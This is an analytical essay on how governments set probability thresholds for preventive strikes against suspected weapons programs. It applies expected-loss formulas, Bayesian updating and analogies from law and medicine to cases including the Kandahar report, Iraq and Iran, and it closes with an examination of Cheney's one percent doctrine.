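# Decision thresholds for acting on weak evidence of weapons intent

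## The decision to act before proof

In November 2001, CIA director George Tenet briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on reports that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist around a campfire in Kandahar, Afghanistan. In *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, Suskind describes officials realizing that al-Qaeda might be seeking a nuclear weapon. The CIA could not quickly find out whether the scientist had offered to help build one.

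A state may suspect that a rival is preparing a dangerous weapon when the evidence is weak and every means of stopping the weapon, from sabotage to invasion, does serious harm if the suspicion is wrong. The state has to decide on an action threshold, which is how probable the threat must be before acting has a lower expected harm than waiting. Expected harm is the harm of each outcome weighted by its probability. Because the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, better intelligence can help a government judge whether a threat has crossed it but cannot determine what the threshold should be.

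Five decisions since 2001 show the range of cases:

- **2001:** the Bush administration had to choose a response to the Kandahar report.
- **2003:** the United States led an invasion of Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.
- **2007:** Israel bombed a building in Syria that it took to be an unfinished nuclear reactor.
- **2025:** Israel and the United States struck Iran in June, hitting the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan that CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes.
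- **2026:** the two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February, with preventing an Iranian bomb among the aims that the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) lists.

Since 2025, writers on AI policy have carried the same question over to foreign AI projects, whose purpose outsiders can likewise only infer.

### The four outcomes

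In the simplest form of the decision, the government either acts or waits, and the threat is either real or not.

If the government acts and the threat is real, it stops or at least delays the weapon, but loses lives and money and faces whatever retaliation follows. If it acts and there was no weapon or hostile project (a false alarm), it suffers much the same losses for no benefit, and has attacked a state that posed no such danger. If it waits and the threat is real (a miss), the other state gets the weapon, and someone may use it. If it waits and there is no threat, the only burdens are worry and the expense of keeping watch.

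A government that demands stronger evidence before it acts will respond to fewer false alarms but miss more real threats, and one that demands less will do the reverse. Only better evidence reduces both errors. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, finds the choice especially hard when a state would gain a great deal by striking first but is unsure that anyone means to attack it. Possible nuclear threats are the leading example. Doing nothing could lead to extreme losses, but an unnecessary strike could also lead to large ones, and allies and voters are slow to support an attack on a threat that may not exist.

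The four outcomes are not equally visible in hindsight, which makes it hard to learn from past decisions. When a false alarm leads to an invasion, the mistake comes to light because the invader can search the country. After an air raid, the same mistake may never be discovered, since the bombs destroy whatever the attacker was unsure about. If the strike hits a real weapons program, nobody can show that the weapon would ever have been used. Correct restraint earns little credit because no event follows it.

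### Terms

**Preemption and preventive attack.** Preemption means attacking an enemy that one believes is about to attack, in order to strike first. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, which opened the Six-Day War and which RAND calls arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the last century. A preventive attack, such as Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, targets a threat that may develop later, because the attacker would rather fight sooner. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, Gray (2007) argues that a preemptor faces an enemy that has already chosen war, while preventive war is a war of choice, or "shooting on suspicion". He adds a third category, precautionary war, in which the attacker has no strong belief that a threat is developing, only a suspicion that one might emerge some day.

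Officials blur preemption and prevention, usually by calling preventive attacks preemptive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were nowhere near imminent. After the first strikes of 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of hitting Iran "pre-emptively", meaning before it could attack American forces in response to an Israeli strike. An unnamed official quoted by the Arms Control Association said the ultimate threat was Iran's "ambition to acquire nuclear weapons". Rubio's claim was about the coming days and the official's was about the coming years, so they call for different evidence. Some cases fall between the two. In 1981, Israel feared a distant danger but believed it would soon lose its chance to remove it.

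A state's capability is what it could build or do with what it has, and its intent is what it has decided, or wishes, to do with that capability. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reports a US assessment that Iran was about a year from a weapon if Tehran decided to pursue one. The one-year estimate is a judgment of capability, while the condition concerns intent. An attack can change one without the other. In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the 2025 strikes had severely damaged Iran's enrichment capability and that Iran had "maintained intent", according to Al-Monitor's *Gabbard no sign Iran was rebuilding nuclear program after June strikes* (2026).

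**Probability and analytic confidence.** Intelligence services long preferred to express the probability that a claim is true in words. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent describes the confusion this caused in 1951, when he and his colleagues on the CIA's Board of National Estimates wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds he had meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor. The official was surprised, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed to the sentence. An official who planned to act if the odds were at least even could not have told from the estimate whether to act.

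American intelligence agencies now attach numbers to words that express probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines "almost no chance", the lowest band, as 1 to 5 percent, "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent, and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent.

Analytic confidence is how well founded an estimate is, regardless of how high or low it is. Two analysts may both put a threat at 60 percent, but one with months of reports from a well-placed source can be more confident in that figure than one relying on a single defector. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, divide confidence into three parts, including how reliable the available evidence is and how far reasonable people could differ in reading it. The ODNI directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in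 the same sentence, because a reader who sees "high confidence" beside "unlikely" may combine the two into a judgment the analyst did not intend.

The distinction caused trouble in the spring of 2011, when American officials debated whether bin Laden was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, and President Obama said he found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that such a range can always be condensed into a single, clearer figure. When a choice must be made at once, decision-makers should compare that figure with the action threshold. Low confidence matters more when there is time to wait, because a 60 percent estimate with little support may change substantially with one good piece of evidence.

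**Standard of proof.** The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before anyone may act on a claim. Civil courts commonly ask whether the claim is more likely than not, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Cheney referred to this test in 2001 when he said that the response to the Kandahar report was not about "finding a preponderance of evidence", as Jeremy Waldron quotes him in the London Review of Books. The Pentagon's definition of a preemptive attack, as RAND reports it, requires "incontrovertible evidence" that an enemy attack is imminent. RAND considers this too narrow for analysis, because a strike against an attack that looks likely but not certain has the same military logic. Gray asks only that the intelligence behind a preventive war be very good, arguing that nobody could ever meet a demand for perfect knowledge.

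The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council placed much of it on Iraq. Eckert and Mofidi, in *Doctrine or Doctrinaire*, describe how Resolution 687 required a complete report of Iraq's forbidden weapons and Resolution 1441, in 2002, required documentation of its weapons programs. Under rules like these, a gap in the paperwork counts against the suspect, though it would prove nothing if the accuser carried the burden.

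### Why intent is hard to prove

Kent begins his essay with a briefing officer who makes three statements about an unnamed country, the "Blanks". The first is that there is a new airfield at a certain spot, with a 10,000-foot runway. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The third is that the Blanks could easily lengthen the runway and turn the field into a base for long-range bombers, and that sooner or later they probably will. The first was established by photography. The second rests on circumstantial evidence (only military aircraft on the field, parking bays built for them) that Kent estimates makes it about 90 percent certain. The officer has almost no evidence for the third, though a government deciding whether to bomb the airfield would most want to know whether that one is true.

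One reason is that states guard their plans more closely than their buildings, which they can hardly hide from satellites. An observer also cannot safely infer the plan from visible activity because, as RAND notes, apparent preparations for an attack may be a feint or a defensive measure. To tell which, a government usually needs an informant or an intercepted message.

Even with an informant, the question may remain unanswered, as it did with the Kandahar report. The scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, was a founder of a Pakistani organization called Ummah Tameer-e-Nau, or UTN. Tenet's memoir, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda's primary threat is nuclear, book says*, says the CIA heard of a meeting weeks before September 11 at which UTN and bin Laden discussed how al-Qaeda "should go about building a nuclear device". Waldron writes that a Libyan informant told the agency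 UTN had once asked Libya whether it wanted help with nuclear weapons. At the CIA's prompting, Pakistan's intelligence service brought in seven UTN board members for questioning, but its interrogators treated them with deference because of their standing, according to Tenet's account in Dawn's *Al Qaeda desperate to acquire N-bomb*. Mahmood also failed polygraph tests about his meetings with al-Qaeda's leaders, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports. This evidence makes it more likely that he had something to hide, but it doesn't establish how much practical help he had offered or whether al-Qaeda could have used it.

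Equipment is easier to observe than conversation, but much of it has more than one use. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can, with more time or a different arrangement, enrich it for bombs. Darya Dolzikova, a nuclear policy researcher quoted in RUSI's *Trump said he 'obliterated' Iran's nuclear program* (2026), points out that even a state with uranium enriched far beyond what a power station needs still has to build a warhead and fit it to a delivery system. A state that wants a bomb will take the same early steps as one that wants only the ability to build a bomb quickly, or something to trade away in negotiations, so at that stage their sites may look much the same from outside.

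There may also be no decision to discover. Kent says of his third statement that the Blanks "may not yet have made up their minds". If so, even a perfect spy in the ruler's office could report only that the ruler had not decided. RAND distinguishes between lacking information that exists and facing a future that is still open. Missing information is the main problem when an attack seems close. The open future matters more with the distant threats that preventive attack is meant to address, and spying cannot remove that uncertainty. The government then needs a forecast of choices that other people will make years later, partly in response to its own actions.

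RAND also observes that leaders can find intentions easier to judge when the threat is remote. They then rely on general beliefs about how such rivals behave, based on the type of regime, its leader's character or the balance of power, rather than asking what a particular rival has planned. But a judgment that comes easily may still be wrong, and general beliefs are hard to overturn with any single piece of evidence. In 1914 German leaders believed that a European war was inevitable and that Russian industry would soon make Russia too strong to beat. They overestimated Russia's growth, and the belief helped push them into war that summer.

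Finally, a suspected state can prove that it has a nuclear weapon by testing one, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has none. It can open its sites, but the accuser may say the weapons are somewhere else. Any gap in the records it hands over looks like concealment, though officials who destroyed things in haste years earlier may never have recorded what they destroyed. The state may also have reasons unrelated to forbidden weapons for keeping inspectors out. Iraq complained that the UN inspectors were American spies, and by 1998 they had left, accusing Iraq of obstructing their work. Such obstruction is some evidence of a hidden arsenal, since a state with an arsenal would obstruct too. How much it should count depends on how often a state with enemies but nothing to hide would do the same.

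## How the costs of error set the probability needed to act

The action threshold depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the harm of a miss. Four quantities are enough for a first version of that comparison and give an exact threshold, p*.

### Deriving the threshold

Let H be the harm that follows if the threat is real and the government leaves it alone, and let e be the share of H that action prevents. A strike that ended the danger completely would have an e of 1, while one that set a program back by a year or two might have an e of 0.3. K is the cost of acting whatever the truth turns out to be, in lives, money and retaliation. B is the extra cost if the target was innocent, such as a new enemy and allies who no longer trust the attacker's intelligence. Each of the four outcomes then has a price:

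| | Threat is real | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | K + (1 − e)H | K + B |
| **Wait** | H | 0 |

Write p for the probability that the threat is real. Waiting has an expected cost of pH. A government that acts pays K for certain, suffers the part of H that it failed to prevent with probability p, and pays B with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is

K + p(1 − e)H + (1 − p)B

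Acting is better when this sum is smaller than pH. Subtracting p(1 − e)H from both sides leaves K + (1 − p)B < peH. In words, the harm that the government can expect to prevent must exceed the certain cost of acting plus the expected cost of having hit an innocent state. Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > p* = (K + B) / (eH + B)

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the unit is arbitrary. Suppose the operation costs 1, an innocent target adds 0.5, and a neglected threat costs 20. If action prevents 80 percent of the harm, p* is 1.5 / 16.5, or about 9 percent. If it prevents only 30 percent, p* is 1.5 / 6.5, or about 23 percent. The quality of the attack plan therefore affects how much the intelligence has to establish. With K and B held at 1 and 0.5, the threshold moves like this:

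| Harm of a neglected threat (H) | p* if action prevents 80% | p* if action prevents 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 75% |
| 20 | 9% | 23% |
| 50 | 4% | 10% |
| 187 | 1% | 3% |

At a threshold of 9 percent, the odds are ten to one that the target is innocent. Ten mistaken attacks cost 1.5 each, or 15 in total, which equals the net benefit of one correct attack that prevents a loss of 16 at a cost of 1. A reader who thinks one correct attack doesn't justify ten mistaken ones probably thinks B is larger than 0.5. Raising B to 5 raises the threshold to 29 percent. B has this much influence because, when the threshold is low, most of the states that just reach it are innocent.

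If eH is no larger than K, p* is at least 1 and no probability justifies acting. A costly strike that delays a weapon by only a few months can fail this test even when everyone is certain that the weapon exists. For a threshold of 1 percent with e at 0.8, H has to be about 187, so the neglected threat must do 187 times as much harm as the operation costs. Anyone who would go to war on a 1 percent chance is making a disputable claim about that ratio.

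H is also easy to inflate. If "the threat is real" means that the state has a weapons program, H is the average harm across all the futures in which it has one, including the many in which nobody uses the bomb. If the chance of use were one in fifty, H would include only a fiftieth of the harm of a nuclear attack. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe a related mistake in medicine. They point out that the formula requires the probability of a disease to be independent of the harm it does. That fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, because they then count the event twice. A government may let p stand for the chance of a weapons program or for the chance of an eventual attack, as long as H matches. If it combines the higher probability of a program with the full harm of an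 attack, it will conclude that war is justified in far too many cases.

### How strong the new evidence must be

The threshold applies to the probability that a government holds after it has weighed everything. How much a new report must add depends on the prior probability, meaning how likely the threat looked before the report came in. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is simplest in terms of odds:

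odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. Kaplow (2024) traces its use as a test to Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who in 1933 proposed accepting a hypothesis when the ratio passes a critical value. For a decision about weapons, the costs of error and the prior probability of the threat determine the critical value.

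A prior of 2 percent is odds of 1 to 49, and the 9 percent threshold is odds of about 1 to 10. To reach the threshold, the new evidence must be about five times as probable if the program exists as it would be if the program did not. Much suspicious behavior is weaker evidence than that. Suppose nine in ten states with a hidden arsenal would obstruct inspectors, and six in ten states with enemies but nothing to hide would do the same. Obstruction then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 2 percent probability to about 3 percent.

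A low threshold can therefore still require a good deal of evidence if the prior is also low. A government that would act at 1 percent but starts from a prior of 0.1 percent needs a likelihood ratio of about 10, twice what the 9 percent threshold required from a prior of 2 percent. If the prior is 20 percent, however, the 9 percent threshold requires a ratio of only 0.4, so the government will attack unless the new evidence is at least two and a half times as probable for an innocent state as for a guilty one. Inconclusive evidence then leads to war, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the suspect.

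Several weak but independent items of evidence can together raise a probability sharply, because their likelihood ratios multiply. The American legal scholar Laurence Tribe gives an example in a footnote to *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), his attack on the use of such calculations in court. If each of three independent items would on its own raise a 1 percent suspicion to 10 percent, all three together will raise it above 93 percent.

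That result holds only if the items are independent given the truth, and intelligence reports often share a source. Suppose two informants each provide a report with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the reports are independent, they raise a prior of 2 percent to 34 percent. If the second informant is repeating what the first told him, the probability rises to only 9 percent. A government with a threshold of 23 percent would therefore go to war if it mistook the repeated report for independent evidence.

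Tribe shows that related pieces of evidence can even cancel each other. Suppose a robbery took fifteen minutes, between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. One witness saw the suspect in a car half a mile away at 3:10, and another saw him there at 3:20. Either sighting alone looks bad for him, but together they clear him because they leave no fifteen minutes in which he could have done it. Tribe also describes a subtler form of double counting. Prosecutors often choose a defendant because of some piece of evidence, so a juror who starts out suspicious because the man is on trial, and then hears the same evidence in court, has used it twice. An intelligence agency makes the same mistake if it puts a country on its watch list because of an intercepted call and later counts the call as confirmation.

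### Signals, verdicts and treatments

Engineers, lawyers and doctors had worked out versions of this threshold long before writers applied it to AI projects. The engineers came first, developing signal detection theory in the 1950s to tell electronic signals from noise. David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in a 1966 book. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the idea with someone peering down a foggy street. The observer combines a trace of perfume, the sound of footsteps and a vague outline into a single number, the strength of the evidence that a person is approaching. The number tends to be higher when someone is there, but it varies, so there are sometimes high readings when the street is empty and low ones when someone is there. A graph of how often each reading occurs with and without a person there shows two overlapping bell curves.

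The observer picks a cutoff and answers "yes" above it. The theory's main service is to separate the quality of the evidence from the choice of cutoff. It measures quality by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The best cutoff depends on the prior and on the payoffs. With p₀ for the prior, Landy's rule in the notation used here is to act when the likelihood ratio exceeds

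((1 − p₀) / p₀) × (K + B) / (eH − K)

In the running example that is 49 × 0.1, the same 4.9 as before.

A government that follows the rule can still have a poor record. Suppose there are a thousand suspected states, 20 of them with real programs, and the costs are the same. If d′ is 2, a government using the best cutoff would catch about 12 of the 20 and attack about 36 innocent states. If d′ is 1, it would catch only 3 and attack 18 innocent states. With evidence that poor, even the best cutoff would miss most of the real threats, so a miss does not prove that the government set its cutoff too high.

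Airport security has the same structure, and Scurich (2022) uses the theory to study how to select low-risk passengers. According to Landy, baggage screeners are in a difficult position because a missed bomb would do so much harm that they should search on slight suspicion, yet so few bags contain bombs that slight suspicion is nearly always wrong. Landy adds that people choose cutoffs badly when one of the two cases is much rarer than the other. Analysts who look for secret weapons programs face the same difficulty, and they get far less practice than screeners.

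In 1968 the law professor John Kaplan applied the calculation to jury verdicts. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half, the usual standard in civil cases. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 91 percent.

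People disagree widely about that ratio. The law article *n Guilty Men* collects opinions on how many guilty people should go free to spare one innocent. Justice Benjamin Cardozo put the number at five where the penalty was death, Benjamin Franklin said a hundred, and a Denver radio host claimed to have heard a thousand. If these numbers are treated as ratios of harm, the thresholds are 83, 99 and 99.9 percent. Under the same formula, criminal courts have a threshold far above one half because they treat a false alarm as the worse error, while governments that fear a nuclear attack have one far below it because they treat a miss as worse.

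Doctors have used the idea since 1975, when Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a method for finding the probability of disease above which a physician should treat. Their threshold is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of treating a sick one. Substituting K + B for the harm and eH − K for the benefit gives p*. Their method covered only uncertainty about the diagnosis. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) adds the chance that the treatment fails, which e accounts for here.

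In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer replaced the single cutoff with two. When the probability of disease falls between them, the doctor orders a test before deciding whether to treat. A government that can safely wait and look again has a similar middle range of probabilities.

Medicine also shows why a very low threshold can be reasonable. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses illustrative figures to compare two cutoffs for reading mammograms. If radiologists flag a woman at a 2 percent chance of cancer instead of 5 percent, they find 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80, but they also wrongly flag 50 of every 100 healthy women instead of 20. Where one woman in a hundred has cancer, the lower cutoff produces about 300 extra false alarms for every one or two extra cancers found. Doctors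 can accept even the stricter cutoff of 5 percent because a flagged woman gets another scan, an earlier return visit or a biopsy, not a mastectomy.

Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker with several possible actions can set several thresholds at once. This applies to weapons decisions because a government usually has options short of bombing. If the running example also includes an act of sabotage that costs 0.1, costs another 0.1 if the target is innocent, and prevents 30 percent of the harm, sabotage becomes better than waiting at a probability of about 3 percent. The full strike is better than waiting above 9 percent but better than sabotage only above 12.5 percent, so a government that compares the strike only with waiting will bomb at too low a probability.

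### What the formula takes for granted

The formula puts every harm on one scale, so whoever uses it has to decide how the deaths of foreign civilians compare with the deaths of the attacker's own soldiers, and how either compares with a damaged alliance. Djulbegovic and colleagues address a small version of this problem by letting each patient weight the harms of treatment against the harms of the disease. In their formula, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much needs twice the probability before accepting treatment. In a war, however, most people harmed by a false alarm have no say in the weights. A government that counts only its own losses will set B near zero and attack on less evidence.

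Tribe argues that the harm of a mistake depends on how it came about. Lynching an innocent man is worse than convicting him after a fair trial, and a mistaken conviction is worse if the jury thought guilt only a little more likely than not. Similarly, a mistaken war launched on thin evidence damages the attacker's standing more than one launched on evidence that would have convinced almost anybody. B then depends on p, and Tribe shows that finding the threshold may require solving a quadratic equation and that there may be no single cutoff. In the running example the effect is milder. If B starts at 5 for an attack on no evidence and falls steadily to zero as p approaches certainty, the threshold is 24 percent.

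A second assumption is that the government has a usable probability. It needs to be precise only when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad house ran from 30 to 95 percent, but a government with a threshold of 9 percent could have ignored the disagreement because every estimate was well above the threshold.

What a number measures is a more serious worry than how precise it is. Tribe discusses a murder case in which a palm print on the knife yields a probability of 0.997 that the defendant used it. That figure leaves open whether he meant to kill, but jurors would probably focus on it and neglect intent, which nobody could quantify. Estimates of weapons programs invite the same error, since analysts can count centrifuges but have no such measure of intent. Pauker and Kassirer were more hopeful, and offered their method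 partly as a way to see how much "soft" clinical data should affect a decision. Both views can be right, because analysts who include a rough figure for intent expose their guess to criticism, while those who leave intent out treat it as settled.

The derivation also keeps p separate from the costs, which people find hard to do. Tribe warns that a juror who hopes the accused is guilty may read the evidence more harshly and also accept a lower standard of proof. Tribe would have lawmakers set that standard in advance and leave juries to find the facts. The nearest equivalent in a war cabinet would be for ministers to agree on the costs of each error before they hear the probability, and for analysts to estimate the probability without knowing which answer the ministers want, though it is hard to keep analysts from knowing that.

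A government applies its threshold to many suspected threats, so errors accumulate. If it ignores fifty unrelated threats of 2 percent each, the chance that at least one is real is 64 percent. If it acts on a hundred threats of 1 percent each, it should expect to be wrong 99 times. Neither figure changes the right threshold for each case if the costs simply add up. But each war can make the next more costly, because a second or third war begins with a tired army and fewer allies. K therefore rises with each war, and the threshold should rise with it.

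Tribe objects that Kaplan's model treats each trial in isolation, when a standard of proof also affects how many people commit crimes and how many innocent people come to trial. Similarly, a suspected state that knows the threshold may change its behavior, which the formula does not account for.

### When a loss would be ruinous

In an expected-loss calculation, a 1 percent chance of losing everything counts the same as a certain loss of 1 percent of everything. Many people reject that equivalence when a country's survival is at stake. A destroyed state can't recover its loss through later decisions, as a gambler can through later bets. Governments also know least about the probabilities of unprecedented disasters, so a rule that relies on those probabilities depends on the least reliable number in the calculation.

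The usual alternative is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, the worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 20. The worst outcome of acting is a loss of 5, which occurs when the threat is real and the attack only partly stops it. A decision-maker following maximin would therefore attack, even if the probability of a real threat were one in a billion. More generally, maximin favors action whenever eH exceeds K and the loss from a mistaken attack is less than H. The threshold is then effectively zero, so only certainty that the target is innocent would prevent an attack.

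A less drastic rule, minimax regret, compares the choices by how much worse each could turn out than the other. A mistaken attack has a regret of K + B, here 1.5, and a mistaken wait has a regret of eH − K, here 15, so this rule also favors attack. With two options, the rule is equivalent to assuming even odds and attacking if p* is below 50 percent, so it makes no use of what the government knows about the actual probability.

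These rules look attractive as long as waiting could lead to disaster and acting could not. In *Who's Counting* (2006), the mathematician John Allen Paulos criticizes the idea that a 1 percent chance of disaster is always enough to act on. He grants that a smaller chance is sometimes enough, since doctors vaccinate people against diseases they have far less than a 1 percent chance of catching. But a doctor who started chemotherapy on a 1 percent suspicion of cancer would be dangerous. Paulos considers military action more like chemotherapy because its consequences are "so terrible and irrevocable."

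The reply can be made exact. Suppose a government cares about nothing except avoiding ruin, and that an attack carries its own chance r of setting off a ruinous war, perhaps because the target has a nuclear-armed ally or already has the bomb. Waiting leads to ruin with probability p. Acting leads to it with probability of roughly p(1 − e) + r, the danger that the attack fails to remove plus the danger that it creates. Acting is safer only when

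p > r / e

With r at 1 percent and e at 0.8, the government needs a probability above 1.25 percent to act, and with e at 0.3 it needs more than 3.3 percent. A worse catastrophe would not lower these thresholds, because acting and not acting both risk it. In the original formula, too, once K includes the risk of a ruinous war, p* never falls below r / e, however large H becomes.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, cannot settle whether to attack or wait, because the worst outcome of both is ruin. A government must therefore compare how likely ruin is under each option. It may still weigh ruin more heavily than an ordinary average would, as long as it gives the same weight to ruin from wars it might start. The risk also accumulates with repeated attacks. If each carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, a government that launches twenty has an 18 percent chance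 of causing the ruin it was trying to prevent.

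## The one percent doctrine

The best-known threshold an official has set for acting on weapons intelligence is 1 percent. In his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind attributes it to Dick Cheney, who he says was responding to the report of the campfire meeting in Kandahar. Taken literally, it would require a government to act on suspicions that are 99 percent likely to be wrong.

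### What Suskind reports

In the PBS NewsHour interview *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind read aloud an account of a November 2001 meeting in the Situation Room. Tenet and others briefed Cheney, with Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, and staff from the CIA and the National Security Council also present. Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda make a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". He added that it was not about analysis or a preponderance of evidence.

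Suskind was reconstructing a closed meeting, and the passage doesn't say who supplied Cheney's words. Later writers have quoted them many times, but Waldron, Paulos and Judis (2006), in *Panic Attack*, all take them from Suskind's book, so they add no independent evidence that Cheney said them.

The people most likely to have told Suskind about the briefing also had an interest in how it was portrayed. His book describes a long conflict between CIA professionals and Cheney over how to use intelligence, and an interviewer for The American Prospect asked whether he sympathized with Tenet. Suskind replied that he had no allegiance to Tenet or the agency, but that the CIA was getting blamed for everything and couldn't defend itself. A CIA officer recalling the briefing might have remembered Cheney as more careless about evidence than he was. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording,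 but it doesn't imply that Suskind invented it.

The South China Morning Post's review, *The One Percent Doctrine*, quotes Cheney without the phrase "in terms of our response", so he seems to be telling officials what to believe, when in the full sentence he tells them only how to act. Cheney was talking about one group of scientists and one terrorist organization, but Suskind derives from the remark a rule for any "unimaginable" event and argues that it guided American policy for years.

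### What the United States did about UTN

Mahmood, the scientist at the center of the report, was a plausible person to worry about. According to *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002), he had designed Pakistan's Khushab reactor, which could make enough plutonium for two or three bombs a year. He left the country's atomic energy commission in 1999, reportedly under pressure from officials alarmed by his calls to equip other Muslim countries with weapon-grade material. The next year he and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, an expert on nuclear fuels, set up UTN as a charity for Afghanistan. UTN did real charitable work. Its projects included a flour mill, nearly finished by May 2001, and the printing of 90,000 textbooks. It also planned to develop mines, including uranium mines.

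Pakistan brought in UTN's directors for questioning on 23 October 2001, so the inquiry the CIA had prompted was under way before Cheney spoke. Tenet also flew to Pakistan to press President Pervez Musharraf. By Tenet's account, Musharraf first objected that men in caves couldn't do this, but within the hour agreed to measures against scientists who dealt with al-Qaeda.

After the Taliban lost Kabul on 13 November, reporters and coalition forces searched UTN's offices there. They found papers on basic nuclear physics, many documents about anthrax, and drawings that seemed to show how high-altitude balloons could spread anthrax or cyanide. The two scientists changed their story when interrogators confronted them with the new information, and admitted to long talks with al-Qaeda in August about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They said the talks took place in a compound in Kabul, so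 it is unclear whether this was the campfire meeting that Suskind describes. Bin Laden told them he had, or could get, some radioactive material. They said they told him that nobody could make a nuclear weapon from it.

On 20 December, President Bush blocked the assets of UTN and three of its directors. The White House's *Day 100 of the War on Terrorism* (2001) accuses Mahmood of telling al-Qaeda what infrastructure a nuclear weapons program needs and what effects the weapons have. In his remarks that day, *President Blocks More Assets in Financial War On Terrorism* (2001), Bush warned that anyone who kept doing business with UTN would not do business with the United States. But UTN had no US assets, according to Sobieraj's Associated Press report, *Terrorists blacklist grows 100 days since attacks*, so the order depended on Pakistan and other states to have any effect.

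Pakistan's cooperation had limits. In January 2002 it decided not to prosecute the two men, although it had concluded that they had broken their oath of secrecy. Press reports attributed the decision to embarrassment and the risk that a trial would expose nuclear secrets. Pakistan released them into something close to house arrest. Albright and Higgins describe two other scientists whom American officials wanted to question. Pakistan had sent them to Myanmar on a research project shortly after September 11, and declined to bring them back.

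The United States accepted all of this. It asked questions, pressed an ally, froze accounts and went on watching. If officials had been certain that Pakistani scientists were giving al-Qaeda a bomb, they would presumably have demanded custody of the two men in Myanmar and might have considered seizing them. So the United States does not appear to have treated the report that prompted the doctrine as a certainty. However, it was already at war in Afghanistan because of the September 11 attacks, and Albright and Higgins credit the fall of the Taliban with ending the danger of a nuclear program under a friendly government there. The war probably did more against the threat than the asset freeze did, but it was not a response to the UTN report.

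In hindsight, the chance that the Pakistani scientists had helped al-Qaeda was much greater than the chance that their help would have produced a bomb. After months of investigation, American officials had no definitive explanation of what Mahmood had been doing. He said he had asked bin Laden for $3 million for development projects. Albright and Higgins think the evidence favors the view that the scientists provided nuclear secrets or arranged for others to do so. If that is right, the claim that they gave al-Qaeda some help would have met even the preponderance test that Cheney dismissed. But Albright and Higgins also judge al-Qaeda's nuclear program in 2001 to have been "rather primitive", and think it highly unlikely that the scientists could have enabled it to make its own plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

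A senior Pakistani nuclear official put the chance that the two men had given the Taliban nuclear arms at "zero-less than zero". Another Pakistani official admitted that in the 1990s he had instructions to deny that the country was developing nuclear weapons, when it had already assembled some. If a government would deny the charge whether or not it was true, its denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the probability.

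### Three rules in one sentence

The mildest reading of Cheney's sentence is that a 1 percent chance of a terrorist bomb justifies some response. The threshold formula supports this when the loss from responding is small enough. In the running example, the loss is 1 for a strike, another 0.5 if the target is innocent, and 20 for a neglected threat. Suppose an inquiry carries a loss of 0.01, plus another 0.01 if the suspects are innocent, and prevents a tenth of the harm from a real threat. Its threshold is 0.02 / 2.01, or just under 1 percent. Questioning seven directors of a charity and freezing their accounts is roughly this kind of response, so it can be defended without a new doctrine.

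Taken literally, the sentence demands more, since it tells the government to respond to a 1 percent chance in the same way as to a certainty. When a threat is certain, action is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it costs, so that eH is greater than K. When the threat has a probability of 1 percent, the same formula requires

eH ≥ 100K + 99B

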